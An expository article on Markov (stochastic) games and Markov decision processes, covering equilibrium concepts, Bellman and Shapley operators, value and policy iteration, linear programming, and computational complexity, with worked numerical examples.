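# Stable Markov Policies in Markov Games: When They Exist and When They Can Be Computed

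## Markov games and what counts as a stable policy

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision makers who act repeatedly in a shared environment that changes in response to what they do. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) credits him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists have applied it to pricing and fisheries. Computer scientists use it as the basic framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error at once.

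A Markov game with one decision maker is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, some rule that depends only on the current state is optimal, and standard methods find it efficiently. With several agents, the best rule for one depends on the rules of the others, so the usual substitute for a best rule is an equilibrium, a set of rules in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Whether there is an equilibrium in rules that depend only on the current state, and whether it can be found efficiently, are separate questions, and the answers depend on the kind of game.

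### The model

A finite discounted Markov game consists of:

- a finite set of agents, numbered $1,\dots,n$;
- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$;
- transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, where $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action;
- a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1.

At each step, all agents see the whole state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each agent then receives its reward, and the environment draws the next state. Poker falls outside the model because some cards are hidden.

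The simplified soccer game in Littman's 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, illustrates the definition well. Two players stand on different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one has the ball. Each chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the two moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. A state consists of both players' positions and who has the ball, so there are 760 states. When a player scores a goal, that player gains one point and the other loses one.

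A Markov game with only one agent is an MDP, because the joint action is just that agent's action. With several agents but only one state, it is a repeated matrix game. The players face the same payoff table at every step, and only their memories carry over from one step to the next. If the discount factor is also 0, only the first round counts, so the game is a one-shot matrix game, also called a normal-form game.

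### Policies

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, classifies policies by what they may depend on. A history-dependent policy can use the entire record of states and actions. For example, a soccer player might dodge south because the defender went north the last two times. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number. In a match of fixed length, a player following one might wait for an opening early on, but run straight at the goal from the same position when three steps remain. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so in soccer it is a table with 760 rows, one for each state.

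The modeller's definition of the state determines what counts as history. If the state includes the defender's last two moves, the dodging player's policy becomes stationary, but the state space gets bigger.

Any of these policies can be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised, with a probability for each action. "Always play rock" is deterministic, and an opponent who notices will always play paper. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each gives the opponent nothing to exploit. In some positions in Littman's soccer game, a defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely, so the attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

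Stationary policies are attractive partly because they are short to write down, but there are a great many of them. An agent with five actions in 760 states has $5^{760}$ deterministic stationary policies, a number with 532 digits. The number of deterministic history-dependent policies grows further with the length of the game. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) treats each of these policies as a single action in one matrix game. This is a valid way to define an equilibrium, but there are far too many policies to list.

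### Value, and why "optimal" needs a rival

Write $\pi$ for the policies of all the agents together. The value of $\pi$ to agent $i$ from state $s$ is its expected discounted reward:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 10. Some authors multiply this sum by $1-\gamma$ to keep values on the scale of a single reward, so error tolerances from different papers may need rescaling before they can be compared.

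*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A row agent and a column agent have two actions each, and play alternates between states 0 and 1 whatever they do. In state 0, the row agent earns 1 if the two choose the same action and −1 if they differ. In state 1, the row agent's first action earns it 0 or 3, and its second earns it 2 or −1, depending on whether the column agent plays its first or second action. The column agent's reward is the negative of the row agent's, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

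Suppose the row agent plays its first action 80% of the time in both states and the column agent plays its first action 25% of the time. The row agent's expected reward is −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. So $V(0)=-0.3+0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1)=1.75+0.9\,V(0)$, which gives $V(0)\approx 6.71$.

Is that a good policy for the row agent? The same arithmetic for a second policy, and for a second opponent, gives these values from state 0:

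| Row agent's policy | Column plays its first action 25% of the time | Column always plays its first action |
|---|---|---|
| First action 80% of the time in both states | 6.71 | 5.05 |
| Second action in state 0, first action in state 1 | 13.29 | −5.26 |

The second policy is nearly twice as good against one opponent and far worse against the other, so neither policy is better outright. Littman makes the general point that for many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent. "Optimal" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies what the other players do, or at least how to judge a policy without knowing what they do.

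Once the others' policies are fixed, the word gets its meaning back. Let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and suppose they are stationary. Agent $i$ can then average over the others' choices:

$$\tilde r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These are the rewards and transitions of an ordinary MDP in which the other agents are part of the environment's randomness. An optimal policy of this MDP is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. In the table, the second policy is the row agent's best response to the 25% opponent. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, note that when the opponents' policies are Markov, some best response is always deterministic and Markov, even if the agent may use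 the full history.

### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a joint policy a "product policy". In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

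The definition does not specify the starting state. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent chooses between a price war, which costs each firm 1, and sharing the market, which earns each firm 1. The policies "stay out" and "price war if anyone enters" form a Nash equilibrium from the opening state, because neither firm gains by changing its policy alone. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out, since it does better by sharing the market once the other firm has entered.

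A perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring that no agent can gain by changing its policy, whatever state play starts from, including states that play never reaches. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, use the full name, Markov perfect equilibrium, and count the absence of such threats among its main attractions. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead include the every-state condition in their definition of Nash equilibrium.

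A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) lets the agents share a source of randomness. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both go, they lose 10 each; a driver who goes alone gains 1; a driver who waits gets 0. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. If one driver decides to ignore the light before seeing it, the other still goes half the time, so always going earns $\tfrac12(-10)+\tfrac12(1)=-4.5$ and always waiting earns 0. Both are worse than 0.5, so the light is a CCE. Two drivers tossing separate coins could not reproduce it, because they would crash a quarter of the time.

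"Coarse" means that an agent who deviates must commit to ignoring its recommendations before it sees them. A plain correlated equilibrium is harder to satisfy because an agent may look at its recommendation first and then disobey. In a Markov game, the device that makes the recommendations needs a rule for every state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) defines a stationary Markov CCE so that the device draws a fresh joint action each time a state is visited. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, one that doesn't need shared randomness.

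### Kinds of game

The most important way to classify Markov games is by their rewards. A zero-sum game has two players, and one's gain is the other's loss, as in the soccer example. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward, so they agree on which outcome is better but may still fail to coordinate on it. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the rewards. The market-entry example is general-sum because the firms' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

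Markov games also differ in who moves. In a turn-based game, only one agent has a choice in each state, as in chess but not rock-paper-scissors. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes an MDP as the extreme case, a turn-based game in which one player owns every state where there is a choice to make. Shared randomness doesn't help in turn-based games because there are never two simultaneous choices to correlate. Daskalakis and colleagues use this fact to treat CCE and Nash equilibrium as equivalent in such games.

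Games also differ in how they add up rewards over time. Discounting can be read as a chance $1-\gamma$ that the game ends after each step, and Shapley's original games had a positive chance of stopping at every step. The main alternative is the long-run average reward, the limit of $\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(s_t,a_t)$ as $T$ grows. The two criteria can rank outcomes in opposite ways. With $\gamma=0.9$, a single reward of 100 now has a discounted value of 100, while a reward of 1 per step starting at the next step has a discounted value of 9. Their long-run averages are 0 and 1, so the average criterion ranks the second higher.

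Average reward is the harder criterion to work with. Littman observes that without discounting, some games have no optimal strategy because a player always does better by delaying a risky move a little longer. Such a game can still have a value, an amount that each side can get arbitrarily close to securing. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* credits Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman with proving in 1981 that every zero-sum game with average reward has a value. Their theorem does not provide stationary strategies that achieve it.

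### What makes a problem hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Doubling the input of a cubic-time method multiplies the number of steps by eight, while a method that needs $2^k$ steps on an input of size $k$ takes twice as many steps when the input grows by just one unit. The input here is the full table of the game, which lists a reward for every joint action in every state. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, so a method that is polynomial in the size of the table can still be impractical for large groups.

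NP-hardness, the familiar notion of hardness, was developed for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a map has a route through all its cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one may be hard, and there may be none. The class NP consists of questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time when given a proposed solution, such as a route. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

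Finding an equilibrium does not fit well into a yes-or-no problem. Every finite discounted Markov game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, so the answer to "is there one?" is always yes. The difficulty is in finding one, since a proof that an equilibrium exists need not show how to compute it. Checking a proposed equilibrium is quick, because it means solving one MDP per agent to see whether any agent gains by deviating.

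PPAD is a class of problems of this kind. One example uses a network of $2^{100}$ points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program lists the neighbours of any point you name. You start at a point with an arrow out and none in. The path from there cannot go on forever, because the network is finite, and it cannot loop back, because the start has no arrow in and no other point has more than one. So the path must end somewhere, and the task is to find an endpoint other than the start. Following the arrows works but may take $2^{100}$ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that is always fast.

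PPAD contains every search problem that converts efficiently into this one. Its hardest problems are called PPAD-complete, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is one of them. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so finding a Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game is at least as hard. Most researchers place PPAD-complete problems between the polynomial-time ones and the NP-hard ones, according to Garrido-Merchán. "Hard" here describes the worst case. A fast general method would be a great surprise, but particular games may still be easy to solve.

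### Four separate questions

For any class of Markov games, we can ask whether a stable stationary policy exists, whether it can be deterministic, whether we can compute it in reasonable time, and whether it is good. For an MDP, the answer to all four questions is yes, so it is easy to treat them as one.

With more than one agent, an equilibrium that is easy to compute may not be deterministic or give the agents the best payoffs available, even in tiny games. Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium that is easy to compute, but it requires random play. Now suppose two friends each choose between two cafés. Both get 10 if they meet at the good one, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the bad café is a deterministic equilibrium that is trivial to find, but it gives them a tenth of what they could have had. A finite, discounted general-sum game always has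 an equilibrium, but it may be hard to compute, require randomness or give the agents poor payoffs.

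## What is guaranteed to a single decision maker

Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is at least as good, from every starting state, as any other policy, including those that randomise or use the entire history. The short proof shows which assumptions fail when there are other agents.

### The Bellman equation

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 3/4 and can be in one of two states. In state 1 it can "keep", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in state 1, or "send", which gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state 2. In state 2 its only action gives a reward of 3 and leaves it in state 2.

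State 2 is worth $3/(1-\tfrac34)=12$. In state 1, always keeping is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34)=4$, while sending at once is worth $\tfrac34\times 12=9$. Keeping $k$ times before sending is worth $4+5(\tfrac34)^k$, which is 7.75 for one delay and falls toward 4 as $k$ grows. So the agent should send immediately.

Listing every plan is hopeless in larger problems. The standard tool is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which describes the best achievable value $V^*(s)$ of each state in terms of the others:

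$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, under the action that makes this sum largest. In the example, $V(2)=3+\tfrac34V(2)$ and $V(1)=\max\{1+\tfrac34V(1),\ \tfrac34V(2)\}$. The solution is $V(2)=12$ and $V(1)=9$, since keeping once in state 1 and then acting optimally gives $1+\tfrac34\times 9=7.75$, which is less than 9.

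The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists, or that there is only one. Let $T$ be the operation that takes any guess $V$ at the values and returns the right-hand side computed with $V$. A solution is a fixed point of $T$, a guess that $T$ leaves unchanged.

Take two guesses, $V$ and $W$, whose largest difference in any state is $d$. For any one action, the rewards in the bracket are the same under both guesses. Only the discounted averages of future values differ, and they differ by at most $\gamma d$. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap, because the action that is best under $V$ is still available under $W$ and loses at most $\gamma d$ there. Hence

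$$\max_s|TV(s)-TW(s)|\le\gamma\,\max_s|V(s)-W(s)|.$$

An operation with this property is a contraction. It has at most one fixed point, because applying $T$ to two different fixed points would bring them closer together, yet $T$ leaves each unchanged. We can find one by applying $T$ repeatedly to any starting guess. The successive changes are at most $c,\gamma c,\gamma^2c,\dots$, where $c$ is the size of the first change. These bounds have a finite sum, so the guesses converge to a limit, which is a fixed point.

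### From values to an optimal policy

Choosing any action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation in each state gives a deterministic stationary policy $\pi^*$. The value of $\pi^*$ satisfies the same equation with the chosen action in place of the maximum over actions. The contraction argument also applies to this equation, so it has exactly one solution. $V^*$ is a solution because the chosen actions attain the maximum, so the value of $\pi^*$ is $V^*$.

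Now let a rival use any rule at all, including one that depends on the whole history. When it reaches state $s_t$, it can do no better on average than the maximising action:

$$V^*(s_t)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\mid \text{history up to } t\big].$$

The history may influence which action the rival takes. But once the state and action are fixed, history has no effect on the reward or the next state, so it gives the rival nothing extra to exploit. Randomising doesn't help either, because an average over actions cannot exceed the best of them. Applying the inequality at each of the first $T$ steps gives

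$$V^*(s_0)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\gamma^T\,\mathbb E[V^*(s_T)].$$

The last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving the rival policy's value on the right. No rival policy can therefore beat $V^*$ from any starting state, and $\pi^*$ achieves $V^*$ from every state, so the agent never has to accept a worse result from one state to get a better one from another.

### Improving a policy one state at a time

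Suppose an agent already has a stationary policy $\pi$ and wonders whether to change it. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

If $Q^\pi(s,a)>V^\pi(s)$, the agent should switch to $a$ in state $s$ permanently. Using $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$ improves on $\pi$. Using $a$ for longer before returning is at least as good, for the same reason, and in the limit the agent always uses $a$ in state $s$. This new policy is strictly better than $\pi$ from $s$ and no worse from any other state. The argument also covers changes in several states at once, provided each change passes the same test.

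If no action in any state passes the test, then $V^\pi$ solves Bellman's equation and $\pi$ is optimal. So changing the action in a single state can improve any suboptimal policy, and a search that makes one such change at a time never gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. In the example, "always keep" is worth 4 in state 1 and a single send is worth 9, so sending passes the test.

If $\pi$ is suboptimal, then in at least one state where it differs from $\pi^*$, switching to the action of $\pi^*$ is an improvement, because otherwise $\pi^*$ could not be better than $\pi$. Repeating this step gives the agent an optimal policy after at most one switch per state. However, the agent does not know $\pi^*$ beforehand, and a method that picks the wrong improvements may take a long time to reach an optimal policy.

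### Three ways to compute an optimal policy

Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly to a starting guess. Starting from zero in the example gives:

| Updates | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Largest error | Action chosen in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | none yet |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | keep |
| 2 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 6.75 | send |
| 3 | 3.94 | 6.94 | 5.06 | send |

The error falls by a quarter with each update, as the contraction argument implies. The policy is correct after two updates, though the values are still far off. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) starts from the theorem that value iteration converges to a stationary optimal policy in an MDP, and asks whether a multi-agent version does the same.

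Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) point out in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that there is no known target accuracy, in terms of the problem's parameters, at which value iteration is guaranteed to give an exact solution, so it is unclear when to stop. They instead use approximate values to prove that some action belongs to no optimal policy, discard that action and start again. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the total number of actions across all states. A randomised version needs, on average, a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of states.

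Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a set of linear equations, then switches every state to its best action according to $Q^\pi$. It repeats these steps until no action changes, which happens only at an optimal policy. In the example, it starts from "always keep" with values 4 and 12, switches to "send", finds values 9 and 12, and stops. A variant called Dantzig's rule makes only the switch with the largest immediate gain before recomputing the values.

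The third method is a linear programme, a problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. For an MDP it is

$$\min_V\ \sum_s V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

Any $V$ that meets the constraints satisfies $V\ge TV$. Applying $T$ repeatedly never raises $V$ and converges to $V^*$, so $V^*$ is the smallest solution in every state. In the example, keeping requires $V(1)\ge 4$, sending requires $V(1)\ge\tfrac34V(2)$, and the third constraint is $V(2)\ge 12$. The smallest values that satisfy all three are again $V(1)=9$ and $V(2)=12$. The constraint for sending holds with equality and the one for keeping has slack, which shows that sending is optimal in state 1.

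The methods are closely related. Dantzig's rule comes from the simplex method for linear programmes, which moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. In an MDP, each such move changes the action in one state.

Graur and colleagues list the running times below, up to constant factors. Here $N$ is the number of states, $M$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $\omega<2.372$ is the exponent for fast matrix multiplication. Yinyu Ye's 2005 interior-point method solves the linear programme by moving through the inside of the region.

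| Method | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Values within $\delta$ times the largest reward | $\dfrac{NM}{1-\gamma}\log\dfrac{1}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$ |
| Howard's policy iteration | Exact | $\dfrac{N^{\omega}M+NM^2}{1-\gamma}\log\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Ye's interior-point method | Exact | $M^4\log\dfrac{N}{1-\gamma}$ |

All three take polynomial time for an ordinary discount factor, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds a lot of computation when the agent looks far ahead. Value iteration takes about 8 updates per extra decimal digit of accuracy at $\gamma=0.75$, 229 at 0.99 and 2,301 at 0.999.

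### When the discount factor is part of the input

The discount factor $\gamma$ can be very close to 1 and still be short to write down. For example, $\gamma = 1-2^{-50}$ takes about a hundred binary digits to write as a fraction, but $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about $10^{15}$. A running time proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ can therefore be exponential in the length of the input.

This limitation is inherent to Howard's method, not just to the analysis. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) built MDPs with deterministic transitions and at most two actions per state on which the method needs a number of iterations exponential in $N$. Its successive policies encode the binary numbers in counting order, and it goes through all of them before it finishes. The discount factor in these MDPs is within $4^{-N}$ of 1. On the same kind of MDP,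 Dantzig's rule needs only polynomially many iterations, whatever the discount factor. Howard's method is slower here because it switches actions in several states at once.

Linear programming avoids the exponential running time. Ye's bound grows only logarithmically in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and polynomial-time methods for all linear programmes have existed since 1979. These older general methods are "weakly polynomial". As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this means that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data, even if the number of variables and constraints stays the same.

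A strongly polynomial algorithm removes this dependence. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines such an algorithm by two conditions. The number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons must be at most a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of their length. The numbers produced during the computation must also have polynomial length, since otherwise a few operations could involve an enormous amount of work.

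In October 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described whether general linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm as an open question, one that Stephen Smale had put on his list of problems for the 21st century. On 24 November, OpenAI released such an algorithm. Kalai (2026) describes this and other advances in the field in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic, and OpenAI formalised the key claims in the proof checker Lean.

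This result settles the case of MDPs whose discount factor is part of the input, including those with random transitions. The linear programme has $N$ variables and $M$ constraints, not counting any sign conditions, and $\gamma$ appears only in its coefficients. Computing an optimal policy therefore takes a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in $N$ and $M$ alone, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. Earlier results established this bound only for a fixed discount factor or for special classes such as MDPs with deterministic transitions.

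Neither of the two classic approaches could have produced such an algorithm in its standard form. Dadush and colleagues recount earlier proofs that standard path-following interior-point methods cannot be strongly polynomial for all linear programmes. The simplex method also fails if it visits only exact corners, because some feasible regions have corners that are too many moves apart, as OpenAI also proved. That obstacle doesn't arise in MDPs, where an optimal policy is never more than $N$ single-state switches away.

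A strongly polynomial bound makes little difference to someone solving an MDP with a discount factor of 0.99. Older methods already work well there, and the bound doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will be fast on everyday problems.

### What the guarantee needs

The proof relies on several conditions, and simple examples show what goes wrong without them.

- The agent must see the state. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the wrong door leads back into the same room. A deterministic rule based only on what the agent sees will trap it in one of the rooms forever. Tossing a coin gets it out eventually, and remembering which door failed is better still.
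- Rewards and transition probabilities must depend only on the current state and action, and must not drift over time. With a deadline, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. Adding the step number to the state repairs this.
- Some action must attain the maximum. If action $k$ pays $1-1/k$ for every whole number $k$, every choice has a better one. Finite action sets rule this out.
- Rewards must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be below 1, or the contraction argument fails. A finite MDP judged by its long-run average reward still has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, but the proof is different.
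- The agent must want to maximise one expected discounted sum and nothing else. Suppose a factory earns 1 and emits one tonne of smoke each day it runs, and a regulator caps its expected emissions at half a tonne a day. The only deterministic stationary policy within the cap is never to run. Running each day with probability one half earns more and is still legal.

### Fixing the other agents

When the other agents' policies are stationary and stay fixed, agent $i$'s expected rewards and transition probabilities still depend only on the state and its own action. Agent $i$ then faces the MDP defined earlier, with averaged rewards $\tilde r_i$ and transitions $\tilde P$. The others' choices in state $s$ follow the same distribution regardless of history, and they choose without seeing agent $i$'s current action. So every policy of agent $i$, including one that uses the full history, has the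 same value in this MDP as in the game.

As in the single-agent case, agent $i$ has a deterministic stationary best response that is optimal from every state, and it can compute one with any of the methods above.

Finding a best response is simple in the alternating two-state game from Garrido-Merchán because neither agent's actions affect the next state. Against a column agent that plays its first action 25% of the time, the row agent's two actions have average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 in state 0, and 2.25 and −0.25 in state 1. The row agent should therefore choose the action with the larger average reward in each state. This confirms that the policy worth 13.29 in the earlier table is a best response, even when compared with policies that remember the full history of play.

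Policy improvement implies that a set of stationary policies is a perfect equilibrium exactly when no agent can gain by changing its action in a single state. To check a proposed equilibrium, we solve one set of linear equations per agent to find its values under the proposed policies, then compare them with its $Q$ values. This is quicker than solving one MDP per agent because it requires no optimisation.

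The reduction is harder when the other players have memory. If an opponent copies the agent's last action, the current state no longer determines how the opponent will play. Adding that last action to the state restores an MDP. If an opponent uses the entire history, the MDP would need a state for every possible history, and the number of histories grows without limit.

Learning opponents are a more serious problem. Garrido-Merchán stresses that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact while their policies are fixed but fails while they are learning, because the transition probabilities then change during play. Even with a perfect model and no learning, each best response assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed. When one agent switches policy, it changes the MDPs the others are trying to solve. Policy iteration must terminate for a single agent because each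 switch raises its values. In a game, a switch is sure to help only the agent that makes it, so a sequence of improvements can cycle.

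## Zero-sum games and the minimax value

Most of the single-agent guarantee still holds in two-player zero-sum games. Because the players' interests are exactly opposed, each can plan for the worst case without guessing what the opponent will do. Shapley proved this in a 1953 paper by changing one operation in the equation for the value of a state.

The players are Max and Min. When Max plays $a$ and Min plays $b$ in state $s$, Max's reward is $r(s,a,b)$ and Min's is $-r(s,a,b)$. All values below are Max's.

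### The value of a matrix game

Suppose first that play lasts one round, and let $M(a,b)$ be the amount Min pays Max. If Max picks its action at random with probabilities $x$, it gets at least $\min_b\sum_a x(a)M(a,b)$ on average, whatever Min does. Max can choose $x$ to make this guarantee as large as possible. Min can likewise choose probabilities $y$ that put the lowest possible cap on Max's average payoff. The guarantee cannot exceed the cap, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the best guarantee and the lowest cap are equal:

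$$\operatorname{val}(M)=\max_x\min_b\sum_a x(a)M(a,b)=\min_y\max_a\sum_b y(b)M(a,b).$$

This number is the value of the matrix game, and a linear programme computes it efficiently.

For example, suppose Max gets $c>0$ if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. If Max plays its first action with probability $p$, it averages $pc$ against Min's first action and $1-p$ against Min's second. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $p=1/(1+c)$, so the value is $c/(1+c)$.

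### Shapley's argument

In a Markov game, the players' choices also affect the next state. Shapley's idea was to add the discounted value of the next state to each entry of the payoff table, and then to treat the current state as a matrix game. The update for a guess $V$ is

$$(TV)(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The only change from the Bellman equation is that the value of a matrix game replaces the maximum over actions.

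This update is still a contraction. Suppose two matrices $M$ and $N$ differ by at most $d$ in every entry. If Max uses its best strategy for $M$ in the game $N$, it gets at least $\operatorname{val}(M)-d$, so $\operatorname{val}(N)\ge\operatorname{val}(M)-d$. Swapping the matrices gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most $d$. When two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$, the matrices they produce differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do $TV$ and $TW$. As in the single-agent case, $T$ has exactly one fixed point $V^*$, and repeated updates converge to it.

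It remains to show that $V^*$ is what the players can actually secure. In each state, let Max play its best strategy in the matrix game built from $V^*$. Then at every step, whatever Min does and however much history Min uses,

$$\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})\mid\text{history up to }t\big]\ \ge\ V^*(s_t).$$

Adding these inequalities over the first $T$ steps gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\ \ge\ V^*(s_0)-\gamma^T\,\mathbb E[V^*(s_T)],$$

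and the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. So Max's stationary policy guarantees at least $V^*$ from every state. By the same argument, Min has a stationary policy that holds Max to at most $V^*$. The two policies form a perfect equilibrium, and neither player could do better by remembering the past.

### An irrational value

In one example game with discount factor 1/2, each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, Max gets 1 and they play again. If both choose B, Max gets 1 and the game ends. If their choices differ, Max gets 0 and the game ends.

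Let $V$ be the value of the game. A match on A is worth $1+\tfrac12V$ to Max, because it earns 1 now and leads to another round. This is the matrix game above with $c=1+\tfrac12V$, so

$$V=\frac{1+\tfrac12V}{2+\tfrac12V},\qquad\text{or}\qquad V^2+3V-2=0.$$

The positive solution is $V=(\sqrt{17}-3)/2\approx0.5616$. Each player should play A about 44% of the time.

The value of this game is irrational, even though every number in its description is a simple fraction. This cannot happen in an MDP with rational data, where some deterministic policy is optimal and its values solve linear equations with rational coefficients. In a simultaneous-move game, the optimal probabilities depend on the unknown values and also multiply them, so the equations are not linear. A program can approximate $V$ to any precision, but it can't output $V$ as a fraction.

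### What survives and what is lost

The biggest advantage of zero-sum games over general games is that we can define an optimal policy for each player. An optimal policy for Max guarantees $V^*$ from every state, and Max can find it without knowing anything about Min's policy.

The alternating two-state game from the first section shows how this differs from doing well against a particular opponent. The first two rows below repeat the policies considered there, and the last row gives the optimal policy. The final column shows the worst result the column agent can inflict.

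| Row agent's policy | Column plays its first action 25% of the time | Column always plays its first action | Guaranteed from state 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action 80% of the time in both states | 6.71 | 5.05 | −1.26 |
| Second action in state 0, first action in state 1 | 13.29 | −5.26 | −5.26 |
| Each action half the time in both states | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The optimal policy earns 4.74 against every opponent. It does worse than the 80% policy against both opponents in the table because it does not exploit their mistakes. A player who has good reason to think the opponent is weak may prefer a different policy.

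Optimal policies are also interchangeable. If a game has two equilibria, Max's policy from one guarantees the value and Min's policy from the other caps Max at the same value, so the two policies together form another equilibrium. Opponents in a zero-sum game therefore don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, whereas the two friends in the café example miss each other and get nothing if they follow different equilibria. This interchangeability depends on each side having a single decision maker. In a contest between two teams whose members randomise independently, the most that one team can guarantee itself can be less than the lowest cap the other team can impose.

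Optimal play in a zero-sum Markov game may require randomization. In the A-or-B game, if Max always plays the same action, Min can respond by always playing the other one, so every deterministic stationary policy guarantees Max nothing. In a turn-based game, however, only one player has a choice in each state, so each state's matrix has a single row or column and its value is a minimum or a maximum. Both players therefore have deterministic optimal policies, and the values are rational if the game's data are rational.

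The linear programme for MDPs doesn't carry over either, even to turn-based games. In these games, the constraints bound values from below in Max's states but from above in Min's, so minimising the sum of the values no longer works.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration applies Shapley's update repeatedly, solving one matrix game per state each time. From a starting guess of 0, it gives 0.5, 0.5556 and 0.5610 in the A-or-B game. To decide when to stop, a user can measure the residual, the largest change that one more update would make. As Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show, the policies that come from a guess with residual $\psi$ form an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with

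$$\varepsilon=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\psi.$$

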